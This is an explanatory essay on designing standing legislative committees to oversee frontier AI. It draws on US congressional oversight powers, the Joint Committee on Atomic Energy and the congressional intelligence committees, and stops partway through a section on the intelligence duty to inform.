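# Designing Legislative Committees for Standing Oversight of Advanced AI

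## What legislative committees can do, and what overseeing advanced AI asks of them

A legislative committee is a small group of legislators to which the full chamber assigns part of its work. A parliament of several hundred members cannot study every subject together, so committees hear witnesses, go through bills and follow how ministries and agencies apply existing laws. This last task is part of legislative oversight, which means monitoring and questioning how laws, agencies and regulated activities work in practice.

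Frontier AI is a new subject for legislative oversight. The term covers the most capable AI models at a given time, including models their developers have not released. A small number of private companies, the AI developers, train these models, and government agencies test, buy and use them. Some legislatures have set up committees for AI or for technology in general, and there were proposals in 2026 for one in the US Congress. Whether such a committee could oversee frontier AI effectively depends a good deal on its design. Its founders would have precedents in the oversight of nuclear weapons, intelligence services and taxation, where legislators also dealt with activities that were hard to observe or understand.

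### The ordinary powers of a committee

Committees of the US Congress have stronger powers than most of their counterparts abroad, but much of their work is informal. Staff call an agency, ask for documents or a briefing, and usually get something. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), these voluntary exchanges make up the larger, unseen part of congressional investigations.

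The public sees committees at work mainly in hearings, where witnesses testify, often under oath, and members take turns questioning them for a set number of minutes. A House committee needs two members present to take testimony, while a Senate committee needs only one. Most hearings are open, though the U.S. Senate's *Committees FAQ* notes that committees occasionally close them, usually to discuss national security. Many committees can also take depositions, which are private, sworn interviews that a committee's lawyers can conduct without any member present. Depositions may well suit a technical inquiry better, because a useful answer about how a company tests its models is unlikely to fit into a five-minute round of questions.

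When requests fail, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legally enforceable order to testify or hand over documents. Every standing committee of Congress has this power. In most House committees, the chair can issue one alone after telling or consulting the ranking member, who leads the minority party's side. In the Senate, only the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs and its investigations subcommittee let the chair issue one without the ranking member's consent. Anyone who refuses to comply risks prosecution for contempt or a civil suit, but Congress depends on prosecutors or judges for either.

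A committee can use what it learns to publish reports, draft bills and shape budgets. Some committees write authorisations, the laws that create agencies and programmes and usually permit their funding. The Appropriations Committees then recommend the amounts. An agency whose authorisation is about to expire must ask for another, so it has reason to heed the committee's requests even when they have no legal force. The Congressional Research Service notes that if an agency ignores such a request, the committee can impose sanctions or try to turn the request into law. Senate committees also have influence over officials because they, unlike House committees, question the president's nominees before the Senate votes on them.

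Legislative committees can influence agencies through budgets and confirmations, but these powers have much less effect on private companies, which don't need annual appropriations to stay open or Senate votes to appoint their chief executives. A committee's tools for influencing a company are publicity, subpoenas and the prospect of a new law.

Hearings and reports can be enough to bring about reform. *Investigating the investigators* (Cohen, 2026) describes how four senators, two from each party, looked into the national organ transplant network in 2020. A single contractor, the United Network for Organ Sharing, had run the network for 40 years. The senators established that its management had led to serious failures, including the discarding of organs fit for transplant. In 2023 Congress passed a law containing many of their recommendations, which centred on letting other contractors compete.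 The case is encouraging, but AI is a somewhat harder one, because the contractor depended on a federal programme whose terms Congress could rewrite. AI developers also sell to the government, but they build their models largely with private money.

Scholars disagree about how much oversight changes even agencies' behaviour. Feinstein concludes in *Congress in the Administrative State* that it has a significant effect on what agencies do, even though Congress is poorly designed to provide it. Ban and Hill, in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, describe the tools as rather limited and say that how much influence they have is still debated.

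The courts also limit a committee's power to investigate. A committee can compel evidence only within its jurisdiction, meaning the subjects its chamber has assigned to it. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), a House committee with authority to investigate "lobbying activities" had sought evidence from the secretary of an organisation that published political books. The Supreme Court read the phrase to mean direct approaches to Congress, and the contempt case against him failed. By the same reasoning, if a charter mentioned only AI products on the market, a developer could argue that its unreleased models were outside the committee's jurisdiction. An inquiry also needs a legislative purpose. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), as Cohen recounts, the Court held that Congress has no right to expose private activities without a clear legislative aim. An AI committee questioning a company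 would therefore be wise to state what legislation it is considering.

Secrecy has caused friction from the beginning. In what historians generally count as the first congressional investigation, the House asked for papers about General Arthur St. Clair's 1791 defeat in battle. President Washington and his cabinet decided to cooperate but also concluded that the executive should refuse papers whose disclosure would injure the public, a position presidents have held ever since.

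### Standing, select and joint committees

Congress has three main kinds of committee, which differ in what they can do and how long they are likely to last.

A standing committee is permanent and has a fixed subject. It usually has legislative authority, meaning it can receive bills and report them to the full chamber. The chamber creates it by a resolution that writes it into the standing rules, which doesn't require approval from the other chamber or the president. The House had 20 standing committees and the Senate had 16 in November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Types and Roles* (2025).

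Chambers set up select committees (the Senate sometimes calls them special committees) by separate resolution, often for a subject that is new or cuts across existing committees. Many are temporary and cannot report bills. But a select committee can also work in many ways like a standing committee, as the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence does with its six subcommittees.

Joint committees include members of both chambers. Congress can create one by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president does not sign, or by statute, which normally needs the president's signature. Today's four permanent joint committees conduct studies or do housekeeping, such as supervising government printing, and do not consider bills. Congress can give joint committees more power, as it did in 2011 when it created the Joint Select Committee on Deficit Reduction by statute and allowed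 it to consider legislative proposals.

Even standing committees hold some of their powers only temporarily. The House adopts new rules every two years, and some committee powers depend on the resolution passed at the start of each Congress. Most House committees can take depositions in the 2025–2026 Congress only because the resolution for that Congress authorized it.

In parliamentary systems such as Britain's and Germany's, the government holds office because a majority in the legislature supports it, and committee seats usually follow party strength. Except under minority governments, the government's supporters therefore normally outnumber the opposition on the committees meant to oversee it, and they can vote down an inconvenient witness or soften a report. To partly offset this, the British House of Commons shares committee chairs among the parties, and Germany lets a quarter of the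 Bundestag's members force an inquiry. But few parliamentary committees have nearly as much control over budgets and appointments as American committees do.

The contrast is somewhat ironic, because the framers of the US Constitution expected Congress to investigate the executive much as the House of Commons investigated ministers, according to Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016). Congress is not free of the problem either. Brookings' *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* (2023) finds that its committees tend to pay less attention to the executive when one party controls both the chamber and the White House.

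### Police patrols and fire alarms

Formal powers are a poor guide to whether legislators will use them. The best-known account of when they do, *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative, to find violations and discourage others, as when appropriations subcommittees question agency heads at yearly hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and then responds when somebody does. The Congressional Research Service illustrates this with the veterans' hospitals scandal of 2014, when journalists and an inspector general reported that veterans had died while on waiting lists for care, and Congress followed with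 investigations and a new law.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer the alarm because it leaves the work of watching to others. On patrol, legislators spend much of their time reviewing decisions that turn out to be fine and that no voter has complained about. When they respond to an alarm, they take up a problem that somebody already cares about, and they get the credit if they fix it. On this view, a Congress that holds few routine inspections may still be doing its job.

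The argument's weak point is its reliance on the people who sound the alarm. Cameron and Gordon's *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (2021) reviews later work on the biases of these "sentinels". People complain when an agency wrongly refuses them a benefit but not when it wrongly grants them one, so the legislature hears about only one kind of error. Sentinels with extreme views may also sound the alarm so often that nobody listens.

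Frontier AI makes it even harder for legislators to rely on others to raise alarms. Customers can complain about a product they use, but only the developer's employees, perhaps a few outside testers, and any officials the company has told are in a position to notice a danger in an unreleased model. Employees may keep quiet because of their careers or confidentiality agreements, and competitors may have their own motives for complaining. An alarm raised only after an accident is of limited use if the accident is very large. Congress can build better alarms, for instance by protecting whistleblowers or requiring companies to report incidents, and the House science committee has advanced a bill on AI incident reporting. Still, the case for regular patrols looks stronger here than it does for veterans' hospitals, though legislators have less incentive to do patrols than any other kind of oversight.

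### Why frontier AI is hard to oversee

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) traces legislators' trouble following experts back to 1887, when Congress created a commission to regulate the railways. A government needs expert agencies to govern a complicated technology, but the more expert they become, the harder it is for courts, Congress and the public to tell whether they are acting well. Developers hold most of the knowledge about frontier AI, so a committee questioning an agency about a model may find that the agency is itself relying on what the company told it.

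Government agencies also use AI themselves. Caputo cites a federal inventory of 3,611 uses, 445 of them "high-impact", so overseeing AI includes overseeing much of what the government itself does. Caputo is nonetheless hopeful and argues that AI could help overseers by translating technical material and letting them search large records cheaply. This would help a committee work through documents it already has, but not obtain those a company has withheld.

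The strongest models may not be public. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news account posted by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes an April 2026 roundtable on AI held by a subcommittee of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Several members voiced concern about Mythos, a model that Anthropic was offering only to selected customers because of its apparent ability to get past conventional cybersecurity. They were reacting to something the company had chosen to announce. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, told the meeting, "I don't have faith in this institution."

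Advanced AI also changes faster than legislatures do. Developers replace their leading models within months, while Americans elect a new House every two years and many parliaments sit for four or five. Committee structures change even more slowly. The Brennan Center's *Congress Is Woefully Unprepared to Regulate Tech* (2023) dates the last reorganisation of committee jurisdictions in Congress to the 1970s. It also reports that the staff of the House science committee shrank by nearly 45 percent between 1994 and 2016.

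Partly as a result, no single committee is responsible for AI. The Brennan Center counted at least ten hearings on AI held by eight committees or subcommittees in the spring and early summer of 2023. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, published a guide for congressional staff that names eight Senate and seven House committees with a claim to the subject. Adding the House oversight committee, which hosted the April roundtable, brings the total to sixteen.

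| Part of the subject | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards and civilian research | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Science, Space, and Technology |
| Consumer protection and trade practices | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Energy and Commerce |
| Export controls | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs | Foreign Affairs |
| Energy policy and the Department of Energy | Energy and Natural Resources | Energy and Commerce |
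| Civilian cybersecurity | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security |
| The government's own use of AI | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Oversight and Government Reform |
| Military AI | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Intelligence agencies | Select Committee on Intelligence | Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence |
| Justice Department and law enforcement | Judiciary | Judiciary |
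| Diplomacy and arms control | Foreign Relations | Foreign Affairs |

Even this table is simplified, since several committees share some of the rows and the Appropriations Committees have some authority over every agency through its budget. The House and Senate also divide subjects differently. Export controls, for example, fall to the banking committee in the Senate and the foreign affairs committee in the House, so the members who would have to agree on a bill rarely deal with each other otherwise.

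Overlap between committees is useful because, if one chair loses interest or is too friendly with the industry, another can take the matter up. But committees seldom share their findings. The Congressional Research Service calls coordination a persistent challenge and says that House and Senate committees work together on oversight mainly after an obvious failure, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. It also warns that agencies can play one committee against another, and a company that answers to sixteen committees could presumably do the same. A single AI committee would ease these problems, but it would have to take jurisdiction from existing committees, which the Brennan Center expects to resist.

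### Four design questions

These difficulties raise four questions about any committee a legislature might set up for AI, and about the older committees that offer precedents.

- What powers does it have? A committee that can only ask relies on the goodwill of the people it is questioning, whereas one that can subpoena records and report bills gives them a reason to answer.
- What secret information can it see? The most important facts about a frontier model may be a developer's trade secrets or classified information, which the state restricts by law to people it has authorised to see it, and a committee shut out of both will learn mainly what others choose to publish.
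- What technical staff does it have? Few legislators can judge for themselves whether a safety test supports what a company claims for it, and without their own experts they have to take the word of the company, an agency or a lobbyist.
- What keeps it going across elections? Members and staff need years to learn a subject like this one, and a temporary committee can lose what they have learned when its mandate runs out.

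## The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946 to 1977

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw American nuclear weapons and nuclear power for three decades, and it is the nearest thing Congress has had to a permanent committee for one dangerous new technology. It could write laws, see secrets that other legislators could not, and hire its own experts. Two of its members served for nearly thirty years. It also became an advocate for the industry it oversaw, which was one reason Congress abolished it. The 9/11 Commission proposed copying it for intelligence in 2004, and *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed copying it for AI in December 2026.

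### How Congress built the committee

During the Second World War, the government hid its spending on the atomic bomb in the budgets of several agencies. The four chairmen of the House and Senate appropriations and military affairs committees knew about the secret work and approved the requests. *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, the Congressional Research Service's 2004 history of the joint committee, reports that Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who published a study of the committee in 1961, thought this informal group might have been the model for it.

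After the bombing of Hiroshima, the War Department drafted a bill that would have kept atomic energy close to the military. Brien McMahon, a first-term Democratic senator from Connecticut, chaired a special committee that wrote a rival bill creating a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, with five members whom the president could remove. Congress passed McMahon's version, though some members were uneasy. Representative Clare Boothe Luce spoke of colleagues torn between dislike of the "vast dictatorial domestic powers" the bill gave five people and fear of going without the bill. The Congressional Research Service thinks this unease may explain why so many members accepted a powerful joint committee to watch the Commission. Neither chamber debated the joint committee at length.

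Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the committee had nine senators and nine representatives. No more than five from each chamber could belong to the same party, so no party could hold more than ten of the eighteen seats. All bills "relating primarily" to the Atomic Energy Commission or to atomic energy went to the committee, which could subpoena witnesses and documents and report bills to both chambers. No other permanent joint committee in modern times has had that legislative authority.

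The Act also placed a duty to inform on the Commission, which had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" about its activities without being asked. This helps considerably when a subject is secret, because a committee that has to ask for information must already know enough to ask the right question. Congress rewrote the law in *Public Law 703* (1954), usually called the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and extended the duty to the Department of Defense for anything involving atomic energy. Every other agency had to supply whatever the committee requested on the subject.

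Senator Stuart Symington's experience illustrates the value of the joint committee's access to information. He had spent eighteen years on the Armed Services Committee and also led a foreign relations subcommittee, but the military refused to tell that subcommittee where it kept nuclear weapons overseas. He learned where the weapons were, how many there were and even how the Pentagon bought them only after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

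Having one committee for both chambers also made legislating much easier. A majority of all eighteen members could decide a question, even if most of the senators or most of the representatives disagreed. The committee then sent identical reports to the House and the Senate. If the chambers still passed different versions of a bill, committee members also negotiated the compromise. Only four of the Commission's annual authorisation bills needed such a negotiation between 1958 and 1977.

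Members had good reasons to stay. They did not have to give up another committee assignment to take a seat, and there was no limit on how long they could serve. Chet Holifield and Melvin Price, two representatives appointed on the committee's first day in August 1946, were still members in 1974, when Price was chairman. Senators held the chair until 1953, and the 1954 Act required it to alternate between the chambers with each Congress.

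Despite these powers, the committee was not influential at first. Green and Rosenthal described it as relatively passive until late 1949, when it began pressing a "willing but cautious" Commission to do more. It fought openly with the executive between 1955 and 1958 and had largely won by the end of the decade. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the committee grew into its role because of its members' personalities and the circumstances of the time. A new committee with the same statute might therefore develop quite differently.

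### Waiting periods and budgets

Unlike most committees, the joint committee often heard about an agency's decisions before they were made, because the law required the Commission to submit certain decisions and then wait. The committee usually held a hearing during the waiting period, and in many cases it could waive the remaining time to speed up decisions it liked. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) set out most of these rules in a pamphlet about its own work.

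| Decision | Days Congress had to be in session before it took effect |
|---|---|
| Licences for a new non-military use of atomic energy, under the 1946 Act | 90 |
| Sharing secret atomic data with other countries, from 1951 | 30 |
| Agreements with other countries on civil uses, under the 1954 Act | 30 |
| Adding a substance to the list of controlled nuclear materials | 30 |
| Long-term contracts for electricity | 30 |
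| Guaranteed prices for plutonium made by licensed companies | 45 |
| Terms for enriching uranium for companies and foreign governments, from 1964 | 45 |
| Agreements on military uses with allies, from 1958 | 60 |

For military agreements with allies, Congress had sixty days in which it could block the deal by passing a concurrent resolution, which didn't need the president's signature. This power to cancel an executive action without passing a law is called a legislative veto. The other periods in the table mostly gave the committee time to respond. If the committee objected to an electricity contract, for example, it could try to get a law passed, but it usually didn't have to. The Commission depended on the committee for so much else that it had good reason to change the contract. According to the Congressional Research Service, the threat alone was often enough to get the committee what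 it wanted.

A new committee could copy only part of this. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not cancel executive actions by resolution. A plain waiting period doesn't have the same defect, since it only gives Congress time to pass an ordinary law. But the agency would know that the president could veto that law.

The committee's power over the Commission's budget grew slowly. The 1946 Act permanently authorised "such sums as may be necessary", so the Commission did not need the committee's approval each year. The 1954 Act required authorisation for new construction and land, and in 1963 Congress extended the requirement to everything the Commission spent. The committee wrote these bills, and from 1957 it used them to start projects that the executive opposed. It never controlled the appropriations that followed. Up to three of its senators could sit with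 the Senate Appropriations Committee when it considered atomic energy. The House Appropriations Committee refused a similar arrangement and, according to observers, regarded the joint committee as an "irresponsible newcomer".

The committee's senators also held the confirmation hearings for members of the Commission. This power mattered most after Lewis Strauss, who became chairman in 1953, withheld information from the committee. Strauss, who also advised President Eisenhower, argued that disclosure would compromise his confidential advice. Senator Clinton Anderson led a bitter campaign against him, and in 1958 Strauss turned down another term. The committee approved his successor, John McCone, only after McCone assured it that he shared its view of how to run the agency. The legal duty to inform the committee was in force throughout the dispute but didn't make Strauss cooperate, and the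 committee needed its power over appointments to get a chairman who would.

### The staff and the lost hydrogen bomb document

The committee had about 20 staff, a large team for the time, since Congress limited most standing committees in 1946 to four professional and six clerical employees. They all worked for the full committee, and a panel of senior members from both parties and both chambers approved each professional appointment. The FBI investigated staff before they saw any secrets. They worked in offices with vaults, soundproofing and an armed guard, and the 1954 Act allowed the committee to let staff carry guns. They visited laboratories to check what the Commission had reported, and they could borrow people from the agencies.

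It is less clear how much science the staff knew. The 1974 pamphlet names eleven staff members and consultants. Two are technical consultants, one of them a retired air force colonel. The committee's best-known director, William Borden, was a recent graduate of Yale Law School who had won McMahon's patronage with a book about preparing for a "nuclear Pearl Harbor".

According to *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues* (Wellerstein, 2019), Borden thought the country needed an abundance of nuclear weapons and saw it as his job to root out anyone at the Commission who stood in the way. He was especially suspicious of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer had opposed building the hydrogen bomb, in which an atomic bomb sets off a far more powerful fusion explosion.

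In 1952 Borden and his assistants began compiling a secret history of the hydrogen bomb. They hoped to show that the Commission, and Oppenheimer in particular, had neglected the project or perhaps sabotaged it. To make the history look impartial, they relied on official records and arranged them by date. But the records were slanted, because Edward Teller, the physicist who had campaigned hardest for the bomb, had deliberately filled them with optimistic assessments of its progress.

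The draft was 91 pages long and explained how American scientists had made the weapon work. Borden's staff needed help with the most technical part, so in January 1953 they sent six pages of it to John Wheeler, a physicist who ran a hydrogen bomb project at Princeton. Wheeler was already one of their confidential sources and shared their anger at the bomb's opponents. The staff classified the extract as secret, although the full draft was top secret, which meant the extract could go by registered mail instead of under armed guard.

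Wheeler took the six pages with him on a night train to Washington on 6 January and read them in his bunk. In the morning he left an envelope, which he thought held the pages, in a toilet cubicle. When he noticed his mistake, he climbed on a washstand to watch the man who had gone in after him. He got the envelope back, but when he opened it the pages were gone. Borden searched the carriage with him and then called the FBI, but did not tell the Commission. FBI agents took the carriage apart and tried to trace the passengers, but they never found the document. They concluded that it had most likely been thrown out with the rubbish, though they could not rule out a spy.

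Eisenhower was furious and summoned the committee's chairman and vice chairman to the White House. McMahon, who had died the previous summer, had apparently approved the history, and the acting chairman, Carl Durham, had let the work continue. None of the other members seem to have known about it. At a closed meeting Senator Eugene Millikin asked Borden, "What can I do, shoot you?" and the committee then dismissed him.

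In November Borden wrote to the FBI's director that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The letter contained no new evidence, but Oppenheimer's enemies, Strauss above all, used it to start the proceedings in which Oppenheimer lost his security clearance.

An overseer should be able to check an agency's version of events. Borden's staff had the access to do this, but they lacked supervision. They chose outside experts who already agreed with them, and most of the legislators they worked for did not know what the staff were doing. The law required the Commission, but not the committee's own staff, to keep the committee informed.

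### The case against the committee

Critics objected most of all to the committee's enthusiasm. Green and Rosenthal thought that its "positive sense of mission" set it apart from other committees even more than its joint membership did. Its members believed in nuclear power and worked to expand it. In its pamphlet, the committee described its "watchdog" function as making sure that the programme was making adequate progress and that the Commission spent its money wisely, but did not mention safety in that description. The pamphlet also lists projects the committee had "expedited and supported", including the hydrogen bomb, nuclear-powered ships and a new type of reactor.

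Symington, who joined the committee late, was disturbed by the influence within it of Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's nuclear propulsion programme. The committee's staff seemed closely allied with the people in the navy who wanted more nuclear submarines. In a 1976 study, the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

Another complaint was that the committee told the rest of Congress too little. It had access to secret data that other committees could not see, and from 1954 it could classify documents it had written. Other members knew little about atomic energy and mostly voted as the committee advised. They also had fewer options, because the committee presented both chambers with the same bill. In 1974 Symington and Price introduced bills to improve the information that Congress received. A memorandum in the Ford Library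 notes that the committee already published many unclassified reports but that many members still felt poorly informed. In response, the committee voted unanimously to report its own bill.

Green and Rosenthal, who subtitled their study "A Study in the Fusion of Government Power", were mainly concerned that the committee had taken over part of the executive's job. It often settled policy in private talks with the Commission, without a public debate or a vote. Some members were uncomfortable with this. Representative Craig Hosmer said in 1960 that there was "only a shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the Commission. Such a committee is badly placed to investigate when something goes wrong, because it may have helped make the decision.

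The committee reasonably replied to some of this criticism that most of its hearings in recent years had been public and that it had pressed the Commission to classify less. The authorisation hearings also gave other members information they needed before they voted on the Commission's money. A committee that did not share in decisions, and heard about each choice only afterwards, would probably have little effect on a weapons programme.

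The committee's admirers also credited it with results. In 1962 one cited the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, the rescue of the first nuclear submarine from hostile admirals, and almost everything achieved in civilian nuclear power. Green and Rosenthal agreed that without the committee the country would have spent substantially less on atomic energy and had less advanced technology. But this is a defence only if the country needed to spend that much. An effective promoter would be expected to produce these achievements, so they are weak evidence that the committee was good at finding problems.

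The committee did sometimes act as a check. Members inspected American nuclear weapons at NATO bases in Europe, and their report on how poorly the weapons were protected helped bring about electronic locks to prevent unauthorised use. Promoting nuclear technology evidently didn't stop members from noticing the military's poor care of the weapons, but they were slower to question the safety of the reactors they had championed.

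The committee's record of passing bills and overruling officials suggests that it was effective, though not everyone agrees. A senior Republican Senate aide, arguing against a joint committee for intelligence, said in Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004) that the atomic energy committee "wasn't really that effective". A political scientist quoted by the Congressional Research Service adds the more useful qualification that the committee succeeded largely because the executive was unable or unwilling to resist it.

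### Decline and abolition

The committee's position weakened as nuclear power became an ordinary industry. Commercial reactors began supplying electricity in the two decades after the 1954 Act, and people living nearby formed opinions about them. Safety groups argued that the Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the same criticism applied to the committee that supported the commission.

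By the early 1970s the members disagreed with one another. Some had doubts about safety, and some wanted the committee to cover all kinds of energy. In 1973 the Commission's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, reorganised its staff without the committee's approval, which would once have been unthinkable. Some members were annoyed and others were impressed, and she got her way. The division was a bad sign for the committee, which had nearly always won when it was united.

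In the autumn of 1974 President Ford signed a law that abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and divided its work between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an agency for energy research. That October the House gave its interior committee a role in overseeing civilian nuclear energy. In January 1977 the House's Democratic majority stripped the joint committee of its power. The New York Times reported that liberals wanted to slow nuclear development and pay more attention to health, the environment and the spread of nuclear weapons.

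Congress completed the committee's abolition with *Public Law 95-110* (1977), which took effect on 20 September. The law divided the committee's files among the ordinary committees of each chamber and required the Secretary of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep those committees "fully and currently informed". Congress therefore kept its right to information, but no single group of legislators had a complete view of the subject any longer.

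The committee's history shows the risk of relying too heavily on a statute for continuity. Repealing its charter took a new law and the president's signature, but the House had already taken away most of what made the committee important. Statutory status, long-serving members and a permanent staff kept the committee going for thirty years, but they could not save it once many legislators had stopped trusting it.

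### How far nuclear power resembles AI

Like frontier AI, nuclear power in 1946 was technical and largely secret, and its military and civilian uses were hard to separate. The largest difference is who owns the technology.

The 1946 Act made it illegal for a private person to own a plant that could make enough enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb. The Commission owned all such material, even if someone else had lawfully produced it. The Act also cancelled patents on inventions that were useful only for making the material or for atomic weapons. Contractors could run the government's plants, but they had to submit reports and accept frequent inspections. One agency therefore held nearly all the information worth having, and Congress could obtain it through a one-sentence duty to inform.

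The same sentence would do much less for AI, because agencies depend on developers for most of what they know about it. Congress could put a duty to inform on the developers, or it could give an agency the power to inspect them and require that agency to keep a committee informed.

The 1954 Act is a better precedent for that second approach, because it allowed private companies to build and run reactors under licence, although the government still owned the nuclear fuel. A company had to describe its plant in detail under oath, and the Commission could ask for more information at any time while the licence lasted. The Commission could also demand records, carry out inspections and revoke the licence if the company had lied about something important. In urgent cases it could then take over the reactor before going through the usual procedures. The joint committee could therefore get information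 about private reactors from a regulator that already had these powers. AI developers in the United States need no comparable licence to train a model, so an AI committee could not assume that any agency had the information it wanted.

Nuclear material is also easier to track than AI models. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and notice if some is missing, but copying a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, leaves the original in place. Training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, which overseers could monitor, though they would learn little from this about what the model can do.

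Waiting periods would be awkward too. Under the joint committee, they counted only days when Congress was in session, so a thirty-day wait could last through a long recess, and by then a developer might have a newer model. A wait might work better for slower decisions, such as an agreement to share a military AI system with an ally, which would closely resemble the agreements the joint committee used to review.

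The politics have changed as well. In 1946 atomic energy was a new subject, and most members were content to leave it to a few senior colleagues. Sixteen committees already have a claim to AI, and many legislators have strong opinions about it. Joint committees have also become less popular. Roll Call reported in 2004 that the House and Senate had spent decades taking back authority from them, and the aide it quoted said that nobody wanted to serve on one. The atomic energy committee also never had to work while different parties controlled the two chambers. That has happened often since, and nobody knows how well a joint committee with the power to write laws would work under those conditions.

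## The intelligence committees of the US Congress

Congress created permanent intelligence committees, in the Senate in 1976 and the House in 1977, just as it was losing patience with the atomic energy committee. By law, presidents must keep both committees informed about secret operations, usually before they begin. The committees have cleared staff and secure rooms for studying classified files, and they have sometimes uncovered a great deal. But presidents can keep the most sensitive operations from most members, and the work wins legislators few votes.

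### From temporary inquiries to permanent committees

Until the mid-1970s, small subcommittees of the armed services committees nominally oversaw the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). They mostly trusted the agency to police itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, and many in Congress later blamed this "benign neglect" for what went wrong. In 1974 journalists reported that the CIA had spied on American opponents of the Vietnam War. Members were also angry that nobody had told them about the agency's operations in Chile and Southeast Asia. That year they passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which cut off money for any covert operation unless the president explained to Congress why it was important to national security.

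In 1975 each chamber set up a temporary select committee to investigate the intelligence agencies, one under Senator Frank Church and the other under Representative Otis Pike. Church's committee documented CIA plots to assassinate foreign leaders and the FBI's campaign to discredit Martin Luther King. Church concluded that the agencies' "immunity from congressional oversight" had been a basic reason for their failures and misdeeds. The House voted against publishing the Pike committee's report, but someone leaked it to the press, which weakened Congress's case to the executive branch that legislators could keep secrets.

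The Senate passed Resolution 400, the charter of its permanent intelligence committee, by 72 votes to 22 on 19 May 1976. *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (Kaiser, 1978) describes the committee's powers over intelligence laws and budgets as unprecedented. The House created its own committee the following year through House Resolution 658. Both are called select committees, but they have no end date and can report bills. Either chamber can vote to rewrite its committee's charter without the approval of the other chamber or the president.

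### Members and powers

The Senate committee has up to fifteen members under the version of Resolution 400 in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*. Eight of the seats go to members of the Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary committees, with one senator from each party per committee. The majority party gets one more of the remaining seats than the minority, so it has a one-seat margin on the committee however many seats it holds in the full Senate. In the House, Resolution 658 reserves seats for members of the Armed Services and Appropriations committees.

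Reserved seats bring in members who already know the related subjects, and probably made the new committee easier for the older ones to accept. An AI committee could not copy the arrangement exactly, because eight Senate committees have a claim to jurisdiction over AI. Reserving two seats for each would take up sixteen seats before any other members were added.

The minority has more influence on the Senate committee than on most others. The minority leader chooses a vice chairman, who presides when the chairman is away and controls at least 40 percent of the money for staff.

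Congress originally limited how long members could serve, to keep them from becoming too close to the agencies. The atomic energy committee, where some members stayed for decades, was a fair example of the danger. The *United States Senate Manual, 107th Congress* records that senators had to leave after eight years of continuous service, and that the Senate tried to replace a third of the members at the start of each Congress. The disadvantage was that senators had to leave once they had learned a subject that can be learned in few other places. The Senate dropped both rules in 2004. The House still had its eight-year limit in 2018, when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the committees.

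All bills on the CIA and the director of national intelligence go to the Senate intelligence committee. If one of its bills touches another committee's subject, such as military intelligence, that committee can ask to consider it for up to ten days on which the Senate is sitting, or fifteen if a party leader asks for more time. The bill then moves on automatically. Before the 2004 reforms, the limit was thirty days. The Senate intelligence committee also questions most civilian nominees for senior intelligence posts, and it can subpoena witnesses and records.

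The committees' other main power is the annual authorisation bill. An agency can generally spend money on an intelligence activity only if Congress has specifically authorised the money for it. The House committee authorises the national and military intelligence programmes, while the Senate committee authorises the national programme and can only make recommendations to the Armed Services Committee about the military one. As elsewhere in Congress, the Appropriations Committees decide the final amounts.

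### Staff and secure rooms

The Congressional Record's *U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Rules of Procedure* (2025) show what it takes to handle secrets every day. A Capitol Police officer guards the entrance to the committee's offices. Staff keep classified papers in a secure facility inside and number each one in a register. If they take any out, they must return them by the end of the day. Every committee member can see everything in the files.

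Nobody can work for the committee without a security clearance. The committee consults the director of national intelligence, an executive official, about what clearance each person needs, but makes the final decision itself. Staff also sign a secrecy agreement that binds them after they leave.

The staff work for the whole committee, and the chairman and vice chairman normally approve each appointment together. Since 2004, every senator on the committee has also been able to choose one aide, who has much the same access to records as the other staff. These aides matter because senators sit on several committees and have little time to read files in a locked room themselves.

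The rules also guard against private projects like the one William Borden ran at the atomic energy committee, by requiring at least five members to ask for an investigation before it can start. Other rules make routine inspection part of the staff's job. The staff director must ensure that the committee considers covert action programmes at least once a quarter, and a special unit audits the agencies. Auditors must have suitable training or experience. There is no similar requirement for engineers or computer scientists, so the staff's technical knowledge depends on whom the chairman and vice chairman hire.

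### The duty to inform

The duty to inform began as a request without legal force, when Resolution 400 declared it "the sense of the Senate" that agencies should keep the committee informed. President Carter ordered the agencies to do so in 1978, and Congress made the duty law in 1980. Congress rewrote the law in 1991 after the Iran-Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration secretly sold weapons to Iran. The committees found out about the sales only after a Lebanese magazine had reported them.

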